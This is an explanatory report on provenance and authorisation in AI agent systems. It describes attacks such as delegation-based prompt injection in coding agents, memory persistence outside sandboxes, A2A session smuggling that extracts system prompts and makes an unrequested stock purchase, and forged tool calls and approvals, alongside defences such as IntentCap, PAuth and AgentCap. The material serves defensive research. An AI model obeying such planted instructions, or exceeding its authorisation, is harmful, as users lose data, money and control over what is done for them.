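| Route | Setting |
|---|---|
| Scheduled task in Claude Code | Full access |
| Persistent goal in Codex | Full access |
| Scheduled task in Codex | Automatic review |
| Scheduled task in Qwen Code | Automatic review |

Claude Code omits scheduled prompts from the record it gives the reviewer, and Codex omits goals. The researchers therefore tested those two routes only under full access, so it is unclear whether a reviewer that never sees the false user message would have blocked the action.

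A scheduled task also separates an instruction from its origin in time, as the lunch invitation did with the approval. Nothing in the new message shows that the instruction came from a stranger's file.

### How harnesses assemble context

The problem extends beyond sub-agents. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, published in September, studied how 12 harnesses assemble a model's input, including the six that He and colleagues tested. They describe each source of text as

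S = (s, ρ, σ)

where s is the content, ρ is the role or rank it receives, and σ is its scope. Scope here means how widely and how long the harness uses the text: for one session, for one project or for everything the user does. Text can therefore gain influence in two ways. It can move to a higher rank, or it can move to a source with a wider scope.

In one demonstration, a user ran Gemini CLI in a sandbox, which should have limited its effects to one repository. An instruction in a deeply buried file led the agent to save text to the user's global memory, outside the sandbox. Gemini CLI would then load that text in unrelated projects, even if the user deleted the repository. An instruction can therefore persist from one task to another, much as a permission does when an approval is saved.

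The researchers used an analysis tool to find sources of context, then confirmed 282 of them by planting random markers and checking where the markers appeared in the model's input. Almost two-thirds of these sources entered at the system level. Harnesses also rank the same source differently. A project's instruction file ranks as a user message in Codex and Claude Code, but as a system message in Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono and Qwen Code. A developer who adds the same file to a project may therefore unknowingly give it more authority in one harness than in another.

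The tool then paired sources to find 1,761 possible routes to a higher rank, a wider scope or both. To test a route, it planted an instruction in the lower source to copy text into the higher one. It then removed the original, restarted the agent and gave it an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5, the copied text reached the model on about three-quarters of the routes, and the agent followed it on 59%. The copied instructions were harmless, such as adding a phrase to a reply, so agents would probably follow fewer harmful ones. But the tool used a simple template that a determined attacker could improve.

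Some text enters at the highest level of authority even though an outsider may have written it. The version of Claude Code in the study automatically placed a project's five most recent commit messages (the short notes that accompany changes to the code) at the system level, and outsiders can write those notes when they propose a change. This is not an escalation under the definition used by He and colleagues, because the text never rises above the level at which it first arrived. To cover this case, a definition would have to compare the text's level with its author's authority.

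Li and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors or maintainers of all 12 harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged them, and the developers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions to reduce the risks. The study doesn't test those versions, so it is unclear how much they helped.

### Extra turns in an Agent2Agent session

The agents in these studies ran inside one harness, under one owner's control. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), by contrast, is an open standard for connecting agents that may belong to different companies. A company's agent can use A2A to find a remote agent, send it a task and receive the result. Each agent publishes an AgentCard that describes the agent and its skills.

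Some tasks take several exchanges. For instance, a research agent might ask which markets to cover before it writes a briefing. A2A therefore supports sessions, in which the agents store the conversation, its variables and the task's progress under a session identifier. Later messages can then refer to earlier ones without repeating everything.

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack on such sessions that it calls agent session smuggling:

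1. The user's agent sends an ordinary request to a remote agent.
2. Before answering, the malicious remote agent sends extra messages that ask for information or actions unrelated to the request.
3. The user's agent responds to them, and the exchange may continue for several turns.
4. The remote agent returns the answer to the original request, which is usually all the user sees.

The researchers demonstrated this with a financial assistant that worked for the user and a research assistant that they had made malicious. In the first demonstration, the user looked up an investment portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant, which asked it a series of harmless-looking questions. By the end, the financial assistant had revealed its system instructions, its tools and its earlier conversation with the user. The log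 contained 17 entries between the original request and the final answer.

In the second demonstration, the user again asked for news. The research assistant added supposed requirements for processing the request, and the financial assistant bought ten shares without the user's knowledge. This version assumed the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, perhaps from an attack like the first.

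Palo Alto Networks gave no success rates and said it had not seen the attack used outside its own tests, so the demonstrations show only that the attack is possible. The company sells products to protect AI systems, which gives it a reason to publicise the danger.

It says that the research reveals no vulnerability in A2A itself, and that any protocol that remembers earlier exchanges could have the same problem. That seems fair, because the research assistant was a genuine participant in the session, and asking questions before answering is a legitimate use of the protocol. The financial assistant decided what to reveal and whether to trade, and its developers had let it buy shares without asking the user. But sessions make the attack easier, because the remote agent can adapt each question to the last reply.

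### False labels and misplaced trust

Both kinds of attack produce a confused deputy. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's account of the compiler to coding agents, which take instructions from both the person who installed them and whatever text they last retrieved. But the two attacks cause the confusion at different points, so a remedy for one may not help with the other.

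In the coding-agent attack, the harness changes the label on text from a file, so the text appears to be a user's request. The sub-agent follows the request, as it was trained to do. Without a correct label, it cannot tell that the request originated in a file.

In session smuggling, the research assistant's messages may already have been labeled correctly. The financial assistant's log shows the exchanges as alternating tool calls and tool results, which suggests that the messages arrived with the lowest level of authority. The financial assistant complied anyway, apparently treating the research assistant as a colleague whose questions it should answer, although it was supposed to treat tool results as information.

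Anthropic's constitution covers both situations. It says Claude need not obey an agent that represents somebody else and may treat one with suspicion if it behaves badly. A model that followed this guidance consistently would refuse the unrequested trade, but the guidance would not stop the coding-agent attack, because the orchestrator is entitled to instruct its own sub-agent.

Palo Alto Networks considers session smuggling less likely where one administrator controls all the agents. This is reasonable for attacks that need a malicious partner, but the coding-agent attack succeeded under a single administrator. None of the agents was malicious, and the hostile text came from a file that one of them read.

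### Keeping the source attached

He and colleagues trace the problem to lost provenance, meaning that the rebuilt input no longer shows where the text came from. They don't test a remedy, but the obvious one is to keep the original label at every handoff. The finance sub-agent would then see that the orchestrator assigned the task and that the phrase "settle on receipt" came from supplier B's invoice.

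This is harder than copying a label, because an orchestrator usually rewrites what it has read. Its assignment may combine the user's request, a line from a file and its own guess, and the harness can't easily trace each word to its source. To be safe, the harness could mark the whole assignment as influenced by the file. But coding agents constantly read files, so nearly every assignment would have the same mark, and the mark alone wouldn't distinguish a legitimate setup step from a malicious one.

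*Conflux* (2026) uses such marks to decide whether an action has the right approval. It records every person whose information influenced the action, and a role label can't remove anyone from that record or supply an approval. If the attacker's text were relabelled as a user message, the attacker would still be on the record, and the claim that the risks were known wouldn't count as the user's consent. The method assumes that the record captures every influence, and its results for running systems don't cover delegation.

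Li and colleagues propose that vendors publish a "context manifest", a list of every source a harness loads, with its rank and scope. A company could use it to check whether its coding tool places outsiders' notes at the system level. The manifest would help people configure or choose a harness, but it wouldn't stop an attack in progress.

### Checking the handoff

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes checks before and after an orchestrator hands a task to a sub-agent. The sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction as a user message, which makes the task look fully authorised. A second model therefore examines the task before the handoff, when it is still clear that the orchestrator chose it, and can refuse it. When the sub-agent finishes, the second model reviews its actions and can add a warning to the result, in case something the sub-agent read took control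 of it.

Claude Code was running in this mode when He and colleagues achieved all 13 objectives under automatic review. The attacks probably succeeded because the checker sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files the agent has read. Anthropic hides the files so that malicious text in them can't influence the checker. The user had asked for help setting up an application, so delegating a setup script looks like part of that job.

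In Anthropic's own tests, the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. The reviewer in the Codex demonstration made much the same mistake, although the user consent it relied on was false. The checker is probably worth having because it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, but it can't establish what the user approved.

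The return check would also be difficult to use on a remote A2A agent. Anthropic can review everything its own sub-agent did, but another company's agent may reveal only the messages it sends.

### Confirming an action outside the conversation

Palo Alto Networks considers human confirmation the most effective defence for sensitive actions, provided the model can't influence the channel used. The software pauses the action and asks the user in a fixed part of the interface or through a separate notification. Text in a repository can't supply this approval, whatever authority it gains. In the second demonstration, the user, who had asked for the news, would have seen a request to buy ten shares and would probably have refused.

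The confirmation has to show the exact action, because the attacker's text could influence a description written by the model. Even an accurate request only helps if someone reads it, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Many of those prompts are presumably for safe actions, so the figure doesn't measure how often people approve dangerous ones. It does suggest that confirmations should be rare enough to stand out.

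Confirmation would probably not have prevented the leak in the first demonstration. The financial assistant gave away information by answering questions, and an ordinary reply to a partner may not count as a sensitive action. For such cases, Palo Alto Networks suggests "context grounding", in which the user's agent records the purpose of the original request, compares each message from its partner with that purpose, and ends the session if the subject drifts too far.

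The company reports no test of this defence, which has the same weakness as the topic-change detectors discussed earlier. A question about which shares the user owns is closely related to market news and could help tailor a briefing, but the answer may still be private. The company also proposes cryptographically signed AgentCards, which would prove which agent was asking but not whether it should have the answer.

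Palo Alto Networks also recommends showing users what their agents are doing. This would have made the 17 hidden log entries visible, but the user would have had to watch and understand them while waiting for the news. The harness could instead limit what the financial assistant may send to a partner. For a news request, it could allow the topic and date range but withhold the portfolio and the earlier conversation.

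## The removal of sessions from the Model Context Protocol

The malicious research assistant exploited the running conversation in an Agent2Agent session. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, also had sessions until its maintainers removed them on 28 July 2026. Each request must now be understandable without the earlier ones. Removing sessions may not by itself stop permissions leaking from one request into the next. The maintainers mostly had other reasons for the change, and they left much of the checking to the developers of each tool.

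MCP divides the work between a client, which is part of the harness, and a server, which is a program that provides access to a tool such as a database or a payment system. The client requests a list of the server's tools and passes it to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, which carries out the operation and returns the result. A developer who writes one server for an invoice system can therefore connect it to any agent that supports MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software development kits (SDKs), a fourfold increase during the year.

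### Connections under the November 2025 version

Under the previous version, from November 2025, a connection began with a handshake:

1. The client sent its protocol version and its capabilities.
2. The server replied with its own, and could add a session identifier.
3. The client confirmed that it was ready.
4. If there was a session identifier, the client included it in every later request.

In MCP, "capabilities" are optional features, such as the ability to show the user a form. They are unrelated to the tokens that Hardy proposed. The handshake was compulsory, but, as Vaswani explains in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), each server's developer could choose whether to issue a session identifier and keep state for each client.

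A server could use the session identifier to keep track of a shopping cart or an open browser. A request to add an item didn't have to name a cart, because each session had exactly one. But the protocol never defined how long a session should last. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the accepted proposal to remove sessions, reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call. Most desktop clients kept one session for as long as the application was running, and web clients typically started one with each page load. A sub-agent might share its parent's session or have its own. A cart could therefore disappear before the next call, or several conversations could share it.

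The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, describes the same hazard. If a developer misunderstood what a session meant, two conversations could share state through one server, and instructions from one could influence the other. A "current supplier" chosen in one conversation might then determine who receives a payment in another.

### What changed in July 2026

The new version removes the handshake and the session identifier. Each request carries its protocol version and the client's capabilities. If the server doesn't support that version, it returns a list of the versions it does support, and the client tries again. The client can ask about the server's features in advance but doesn't have to.

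Suppose an agent is adding a payment to a batch. Under the old version, after the handshake, a simplified request might look like this:

```
POST /mcp
Mcp-Session-Id: 1868a90c

call tool: add_payment
arguments: supplier = "A", amount = 400
```

Under the new version, it would look like this:

```
POST /mcp
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: add_payment

call tool: add_payment
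arguments: batch_id = "bat_7f3a", supplier = "A", amount = 400
client capabilities: none
```

Where the server requires a login, both requests would also carry an access token.

The old request relied on the session to identify the batch, while the new one uses an explicit handle, `bat_7f3a`. The server creates this handle when the model requests a new batch, and the model includes it in later calls. MCP treats the handle as ordinary text, and the server still stores the batch.

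Naming the target also removes a weakness like the one in the password incident, because a payment can no longer go to whichever batch is open.

The tool's name appears twice in the new request so that a gateway, which forwards traffic to servers, can read it without opening the body. The server must reject a request if the two names differ. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that otherwise the gateway could authorise one operation while the server carried out another.

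Sessions won't disappear everywhere at once, because a client that supports both versions of the protocol can still use the old one with a server that hasn't been updated.

### Why the maintainers removed sessions

Developers wanted better reliability and scalability, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A busy service runs several copies of its server and uses a load balancer to share requests among them. With sessions, the copy that began a conversation might be the only one that held its state, so the operator had to keep sending the client back to that copy or give all the copies a shared store. If a copy failed, the client could lose its session and have to start again, according to the Model Context Protocol's proposal to remove the handshake. Now that the protocol has no sessions, any copy can handle any request.

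Another reason for removing sessions was the number of requests they required in hierarchies of agents. Under the old version, a server's list of tools could differ between sessions, so each new sub-agent had to fetch the list again from every server. With 20 sub-agents and five servers, that meant 20 × 5 = 100 requests. The orchestrator can now fetch each server's list once, with five requests in total, and share it with the sub-agents.

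Handles also let agents share some things and keep others separate. In Alexander's example, several sub-agents research products for one order. They need the same shopping cart but separate browsers. If they share a session, they interfere with one another's browsing, and if they have separate sessions, they can't share the cart. With handles, the orchestrator gives them all the same cart handle, and each creates its own browser.

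Removing sessions seems to have seriously affected few servers. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90% did not use session identifiers in their own code. Only 2.5% stored application data under them, and 0.5% tied login information to them. A language model classified the servers, and the results may not hold for commercial ones.

Security was a smaller part of the argument, but Alexander identifies one existing weakness. MCP's Python SDK directed requests by session identifier without checking that the authenticated user had created the session. Anyone with an account who obtained another user's session identifier could take over the session. A server that accepts a handle without checking its owner would have the same flaw.

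### A stateless protocol and a stateless check

In a stateless protocol, the server can interpret each request without remembering earlier ones. This property is separate from the stateless check described earlier, which decides whether to allow an action. A server using the new version of MCP could make every requested payment without any check, while a server using the old version could check every payment against current policy.

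The application behind a stateless protocol can still keep records. The payment server has to store which batches exist and who owns them. A check can look up a batch's owner and still be stateless, because it relies on the service's own records rather than an agent's memory.

The change also doesn't affect the conversation, because MCP covers messages between the client and the server, while the orchestrator's history, summaries and handoffs stay on the client's side. In the invoice example, the server would receive a complete request to pay 900 to supplier B, with no sign that the orchestrator had guessed what "the other one" meant and no evidence that the user had agreed.

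Some developers had relied on the session to establish who was calling, for whom and as part of which task. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that this information must now be included in the request or come from a lasting record. The fields that MCP requires don't supply it. According to the protocol's changelog, each request must contain the protocol version and client capabilities, while the name of the client software is only recommended. The client supplies that name itself, so it doesn't prove who is calling.

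### What a server still has to verify

Consider a payment server that requires users to log in. When an agent asks it to add a payment to a batch, the server has four things to verify:

allow = valid token AND intended for this server AND sufficient scope AND caller may use this handle

The client presents an access token, which an authorisation server issues after the user logs in and consents. The payment server has to confirm that the token is genuine and hasn't expired. Someone who steals a token could make requests that look legitimate, so the specification recommends short-lived tokens.

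The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it, so a token for a calendar server won't work at the payment server. The payment server also must not forward the token it received to another service, such as a bank, and needs a separate token for that service. If it forwarded the original token, the bank might assume that the payment server had already checked the request, which would create another confused deputy.

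A token's scope lists the kinds of action it allows, such as reading invoices or making payments. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns against relying on the scope without the server's own authorisation rules. A scope for making payments doesn't normally specify that the user approved only a payment of 400 to supplier A.

Scopes can also build up. When a server refuses an action because the token lacks a scope, the client can ask for a wider token. Under the guidance, it should request the new scope together with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. The server then doesn't have to track each client's scopes. But in the invoice example, a token that began as read-only could gain permission to pay at the second request and keep it during the lunch invitation and afterwards. The same guidance recommends starting with as few scopes as possible, but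 a client may request every scope on offer if the server doesn't specify which ones it needs.

When a caller presents a handle, the server has to check that the caller may use the batch it refers to. *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing each item under a combination of the user's identity and the handle, with the identity taken from the verified token. If the client could supply the identity, an attacker could claim to be the owner.

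A capability in Hardy's sense works differently, because anyone who holds the token has permission. That is safe if the operating system controls who holds each token. An MCP handle passes through the model's text, so it can end up in a chat log or a sub-agent's instructions. Alexander compares it to the identifier in a Google Docs link, which anyone can see but doesn't give everyone access to the document.

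A server without a login has no identity to check, so it has to accept anyone who has the handle. Alexander recommends that such handles contain at least 128 random bits and expire after a limited time. An attacker would then have almost no chance of guessing one, but could still use one that leaked.

### The wrong user or the wrong task

Suppose Alice's finance sub-agent creates the batch `bat_7f3a` for a payment to supplier A. The payment server follows the recommendation and stores the batch under Alice's identity. Here is what happens if agents later present the handle in other circumstances, each with a valid token that covers payments:

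| Who presents the handle | Identity in the token | Result of the ownership check |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's finance sub-agent, to pay supplier A | Alice | Passes, correctly |
| Bob's agent, which found the handle in a log | Bob | Fails, correctly |
| Alice's mail sub-agent, to pay a restaurant deposit | Alice | Passes, although Alice didn't authorise the deposit |
| Bob's request, through an orchestrator with one account for all users | The orchestrator | Passes if the orchestrator also created the batch under that account |

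The ownership check works well against Bob's own agent. It doesn't catch the restaurant deposit, because the recommended record identifies the user but not the task. Making the handle harder to guess wouldn't help either, since the orchestrator already has it.

Alexander considers the risk that a model gets a character of a handle wrong or loses the handle when the harness compacts the conversation. With context switching, the model could also pass on a real handle from the wrong task. Alexander presents letting the model decide what to share and what to isolate as an advantage. That is convenient for shopping carts, but it relies on the model's grasp of the conversation, which the attack disrupts.

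The server could store more with the batch, such as the permitted payee, the maximum amount and an expiry time. It would then refuse the restaurant deposit because the payee wouldn't match. To check the task itself, the server would need a trustworthy statement of which task the call belonged to, and a description written by the confused orchestrator wouldn't be enough.

The shared account in the last row needs a different remedy, a token that identifies the user behind each request. Without one, the server can't distinguish Alice from Bob.

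### State that passes through the client

A server sometimes needs an answer from the user in the middle of a call. It might ask, "Pay 900 to supplier B?" Under the old version, it could keep a connection open while it waited. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the new procedure:

1. The client calls the tool.
2. The server returns its question, and can attach a block of data called `requestState` that records how far it had got.
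3. The client obtains an answer.
4. The client repeats the original call, adding the answer and an exact copy of `requestState`.

Any copy of the server can then finish the job, because the client returns the server's saved state, `requestState`, with the request. That state could have been changed while the client held it, so the specification requires servers to treat it as data an attacker controls, and to protect it against tampering if it affects authorisation.

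One common protection is a message authentication code:

t = HMAC(k, m)

Here, m is the state, k is a secret key that only the server's copies hold, and t is a short tag. The server sends out m and t together. When they come back, it recalculates the tag and rejects the request if the result differs from t. Without k, an attacker can't produce a valid tag for an altered m.

An earlier post from the Model Context Protocol (2026), on the release candidate, inadvertently shows why this is needed. In its example, a server asks, "Delete 3 files?" and attaches some state encoded in base64, which anyone can decode. The state consists of a step number and a list of files named a, b and c, and it has no tag. If a real server relied on such a list, a malicious client could replace the files after the user had agreed. The post was only illustrating the format, and the example in the final specification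 contains protected data.

A tag shows that the server wrote the state, but not that the state belongs with the current request. The specification therefore recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in the protected data. Suppose Alice approves a payment of 400 to supplier A, and an agent mistakenly attaches the resulting state to a request to pay 900 to supplier B. The fingerprint won't match, so the server will refuse the request. This is a useful defence against context switching, but only for calls that use this procedure. The same state could also work twice for the same request before it expires, unless the server records its use.

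Protecting the state doesn't protect the answer either. The client supplies that separately, so a faulty harness could answer "yes" without asking Alice.

The Model Context Protocol's SDKs give developers different amounts of help with protecting state. The Python SDK's documentation page *request_state* describes a component that protects outgoing state and verifies it on return. According to its beta documentation, the TypeScript SDK applies no protection by itself but offers an optional helper, which gives the state a lifetime of ten minutes by default. A developer who overlooks the helper could follow the rest of the procedure correctly and still accept altered state.

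### Tool calls without proof of their origin

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented related flaws in agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel. The flaws were in the vendors' own software, not in the new version of MCP.

A harness should carry out only the tool calls that its model writes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the affected software accepted data formatted as a tool call, or as an approval for one, without checking where it came from. In several of the attacks the model never ran, so its training and instructions to refuse harmful requests couldn't stop them.

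| Software | What it accepted | What the attacker needed | What the fix does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's AgentCore harness | A tool call in the last message of a request | Permission to send requests to the harness | Rejects tool calls supplied this way |
| Google's Agent Development Kit, tool confirmations | A forged approval in the session history | A way to add or change events in that history | Compares the approval with the original call |
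| Google's Agent Development Kit, resumable mode | A tool call inside a user message | A way to submit such a message | Rejects tool calls in user messages |
| Vercel's adapters for Codex and OpenCode | A request from a process that appeared to be an approved helper | Code already running in the agent's sandbox | Requires a one-time authorisation matching the model's call |

AWS's security bulletin, *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), says the possible damage was limited to the tools that a customer had connected to the harness. AWS fixed the service on its own side, so customers didn't have to install anything.

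INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, reports that the confirmation step in Google's software didn't verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the approved arguments matched the original call. Google added these checks in version 2.5.0, which also fixed the resumable mode.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026), on Vercel's OpenCode adapter, warns that hostile code could look up secrets or call cloud services. Vercel fixed the OpenCode adapter in version 1.0.28 and the Codex adapter in version 1.0.29. The public advisories don't address whether anyone exploited any of these flaws before the fixes.

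The AWS, Google and Vercel systems all failed to check provenance. The AWS case shows most clearly that state inside a request needs verification. The caller supplied part of the conversation, and the harness treated it as the model's decision. Google's forged approvals were in the session history, so keeping state in a session is no safer if an attacker can write to the session. Vercel's flaw concerned the identity of a program and had little to do with where the state was kept.

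A separate Vercel fix from June addressed a problem more like the one with `requestState`. A client could forge the user's approval of a tool call and send it back when the agent resumed work. Vercel now offers signed approvals, which developers have to turn on, and checks the tool's inputs again before continuing.

AWS has also left similar behaviour in Strands, its open-source framework for building agents. On 5 August, The Hacker News confirmed that Strands would still run a tool call found in the latest message without calling the model. A proposal to remove this shortcut had closed in June without being adopted. AWS instead warned developers to build the message history from their own application, not from input that a caller can influence. An application that follows this advice isn't exposed to outsiders in the same way, but the protection depends on every developer knowing about the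 warning.

Proof that a model produced a call doesn't show that the user authorised it. In the invoice example, the finance sub-agent produces the request to pay 900 to supplier B. Vercel's new check would accept that request because the tool and the amount would match what the model wrote.

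## Permissions tied to one task and checked at every action

A payment service can refuse the payment to supplier B only if it has a record of what the user authorised, kept where the confused orchestrator can't change it. Several research systems from 2026 create this record by deriving narrow permissions from the user's current task. Ordinary code then checks each proposed action against those permissions before it takes effect. The Source defence in *MasDrift* was a simple version, with one rule for each tool. IntentCap, PAuth and AgentCap also control individual values in a tool call, such as the payee.

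### IntentCap and the source of each value

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a code repository that the user names. Hidden text in one PDF tells the agent to use the attacker's repository instead. A list of permitted tools wouldn't catch this, because the agent is allowed to post reports and the attacker's repository looks like any other. The agent can also post to the wrong repository without an attacker, if it mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

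Their system, IntentCap, lets each source of text fill only certain fields of a permission:

- The user's request supplies the goal, the chosen files, the destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions supply the procedure.
- Tool descriptions supply the available operations and the arguments they accept.
- Results from tools and files supply observed values, such as the contents of a table.

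The PDF can therefore fill in the text of the report but not the name of the repository. IntentCap applies this rule in five steps:

1. Software labels each input by where it arrived, so a user message counts as the user's intent and a tool's response as an observed value.
2. It extracts the most that the user's message could authorise, such as the selected files and named destinations.
3. A language model proposes a lease, a short-lived permission for one operation with set arguments, a number of uses and an expiry.
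4. Ordinary code checks that every field came from the right source and that the lease stays within what the user authorised. For the repository's name, it requires a pointer to the user's own words.
5. If the lease passes, the action goes ahead and uses it up.

Zheng and colleagues trust the software that labels, extracts, checks and enforces, but not the model, which can only propose leases. But labelling by position could be a weakness in a hierarchy. In the delegation attack on coding agents, the harness delivered an attacker's text to a sub-agent as a user message, and a labeller that went by position would have treated it as the user's intent. Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker may control messages from other agents, so their labeller would have to distinguish an orchestrator's assignment from something the user typed.

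The tests of the checker used recorded actions from four benchmarks and did not run agents under attack. The checker accepted nothing unsafe among 3,746 security-sensitive events. It also covered all 3,813 harmless actions in a set of customer-service tasks and failed two of 2,556 checks against the expected results.

A more informative test removed the separation between sources. When the researchers merged all four into one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 94% of the 3,823 events it should have rejected. Merging only tool descriptions with observed values still let through 43%. Keeping the sources apart therefore does most of the work. The researchers have not yet measured the delay, the success of attacks on a live agent, or whether an attacker could fool the labelling. (They published the code under the name "agentcap", but AgentCap, described below, is a different system.)

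### PAuth and the values in each call

OAuth is the standard behind most screens where you decide whether an app may use your account. Like the token scopes described earlier, its permissions can cover transfers without limiting the amount or recipient. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose PAuth, in which the task determines which calls a service should accept.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to check a Citi credit card and, if the balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. PAuth handles the request as follows:

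1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. Each bank's own language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the program still breaks the restrictions after two retries, the bank authorises nothing in advance.
3. Ordinary code extracts the calls this bank should expect, with the calculations and conditions behind them. The researchers call the result a slice.
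4. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs its answer.
5. When the agent asks Chase to pay, Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and works out the amount for itself:

amount = 1,200 / 4 = 300

If the agent asks for $301, or for $300 to go to somebody else, the call doesn't match and Chase asks the user.

PAuth requires no trust in the agent, but it does require trust in several other parties. Each bank's model must translate the task correctly, each bank must report its own data truthfully, and the user must review the task carefully before signing it. PAuth also reduces privacy, because every service involved reads the text of the task.

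Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark called AuthBench, which is separate from the AuthorizationBench described earlier. It contains 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and 634 wrong calls that change an amount or recipient, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition. When the researchers made the wording of every task explicit, PAuth accepted every task and blocked every wrong call. But PAuth blocks a call by having the service ask the user, so the protection still depends on the user reading the question.

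With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a question. The other 29 were vague or referred to information elsewhere, such as one that told the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels". Asking was the right response, but the result suggests that people would see many more questions in ordinary use than the perfect score implies. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model and the type of task, and each service has to pay for its own translation.

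PAuth leaves part of the context-switching problem to the services. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it authorises an agent, not a session, so an agent could repeat an authorised call from another session unless the service keeps sessions apart. A PAuth rule also contains no count of uses, so a second, identical payment would apparently match the same rule unless the bank recorded the first.

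### AgentCap and permissions for one session

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) relies more on rules that a developer writes in advance for a whole application. Before each tool call, the agent states a purpose and requests permission. If the request passes seven checks, AgentCap issues a signed token for that agent, session, action and resource. A gateway checks the token again just before the call reaches the tool.

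Their example of a rule for sending money has these conditions:

- The token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.
- The agent must already hold permission to check the account balance.
- The stated purpose must be to pay a bill or send a payment.
- The recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's task, and not only in a document the agent has read.
- The agent must have a trust score of at least 0.8.

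AgentCap relies on its own software and keys, and on the developer's judgement about which sources to trust and which values to protect. This rule protects the recipient but not the amount, so it wouldn't stop supplier B's corrected invoice from raising a payment to 9,000. The stated purpose comes from the model, so it doesn't prove what the user wanted.

The trust score could also block legitimate payments after a single mistaken refusal. Under the default settings, an agent starts at 0.8 and each refusal multiplies its score by 0.7, so one refusal lowers it to 0.56. Each normal action then raises a score t to t + 0.01(1 − t), so the agent would need 79 normal actions before it could send money again under this rule.

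The researchers tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attacks hidden in the results of tool calls.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks succeeding without AgentCap | Attacks succeeding with it | Fall in harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
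| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks sought a written reply instead of an action, which a check on tool calls can't stop. Others used values that the rules had left unprotected. The researchers wrote the rules after reading the benchmark's tasks, but didn't change them once the tests began. A developer can't read every future request in advance, so the loss of useful work might be greater in practice. Each check takes less than 0.2 milliseconds.

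### Nine attempts to misuse delegated authority

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also built five small scenarios to test parts of AgentCap separately. In one, a task needed four of eight available permissions, and AgentCap issued only those four. In another, it completed the user's workflow and blocked three malicious calls. A simpler system that limited only how long permissions lasted and how many times they could be used let eight calls through before reaching its usage limit. Another scenario tested two forbidden pairs of permissions, which would be dangerous in combination, and AgentCap blocked both.

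The remaining two scenarios come closest to a context-switching attack on a hierarchy. They tested whether an agent could expand the authority it had received from another agent or reuse it in an unrelated session. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts.

When one agent delegates to another, AgentCap compares the new permission with the original. If a is the action, r the resource, b the number of uses, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed, then the new values, marked with a dash, must satisfy:

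a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

A sub-agent with permission for one payment can't turn it into permission for two. An agent in another conversation can't use that permission either, because the token specifies the session and the agent that may hold it.

Nine rejected attacks are weak evidence of security. Even if they were random, independent samples of all possible attacks, they would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 28%, since 0.72⁹ is about 0.05. They weren't random, because the people who wrote the software also chose the attacks, and ordinary code gives the same result every time the same attack is tried. The result shows that AgentCap enforces its rules in nine situations its designers anticipated, but an attacker would look for a situation they hadn't anticipated.

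Session checks also don't help when the topic changes within one conversation, as it does in the invoice example. Supplier A would still appear in the user's messages after the first payment, and the published rule doesn't stop the agent from requesting another token. AgentCap might therefore allow a second payment to supplier A. The AgentCap paper leaves for future work how to track where information came from as it passes through summaries, memory and changes of session.

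### A compromised model without a harmful result

A fall in successful attacks doesn't reveal whether the model resisted the attack or the tool refused its request. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, an October 2026 study, measures the two separately:

harmful execution = the request exceeds the task's permissions AND the service carries it out

Hagverdiyev recorded one request at a time and submitted it unchanged to a service with broad permissions and to three with narrow ones. He reset the service before each submission. He calls this paired replay, which is unrelated to replay attacks. Running a model separately under each set of permissions would make the comparison unreliable, because the model might try to delete a file in one run and read it in the next.

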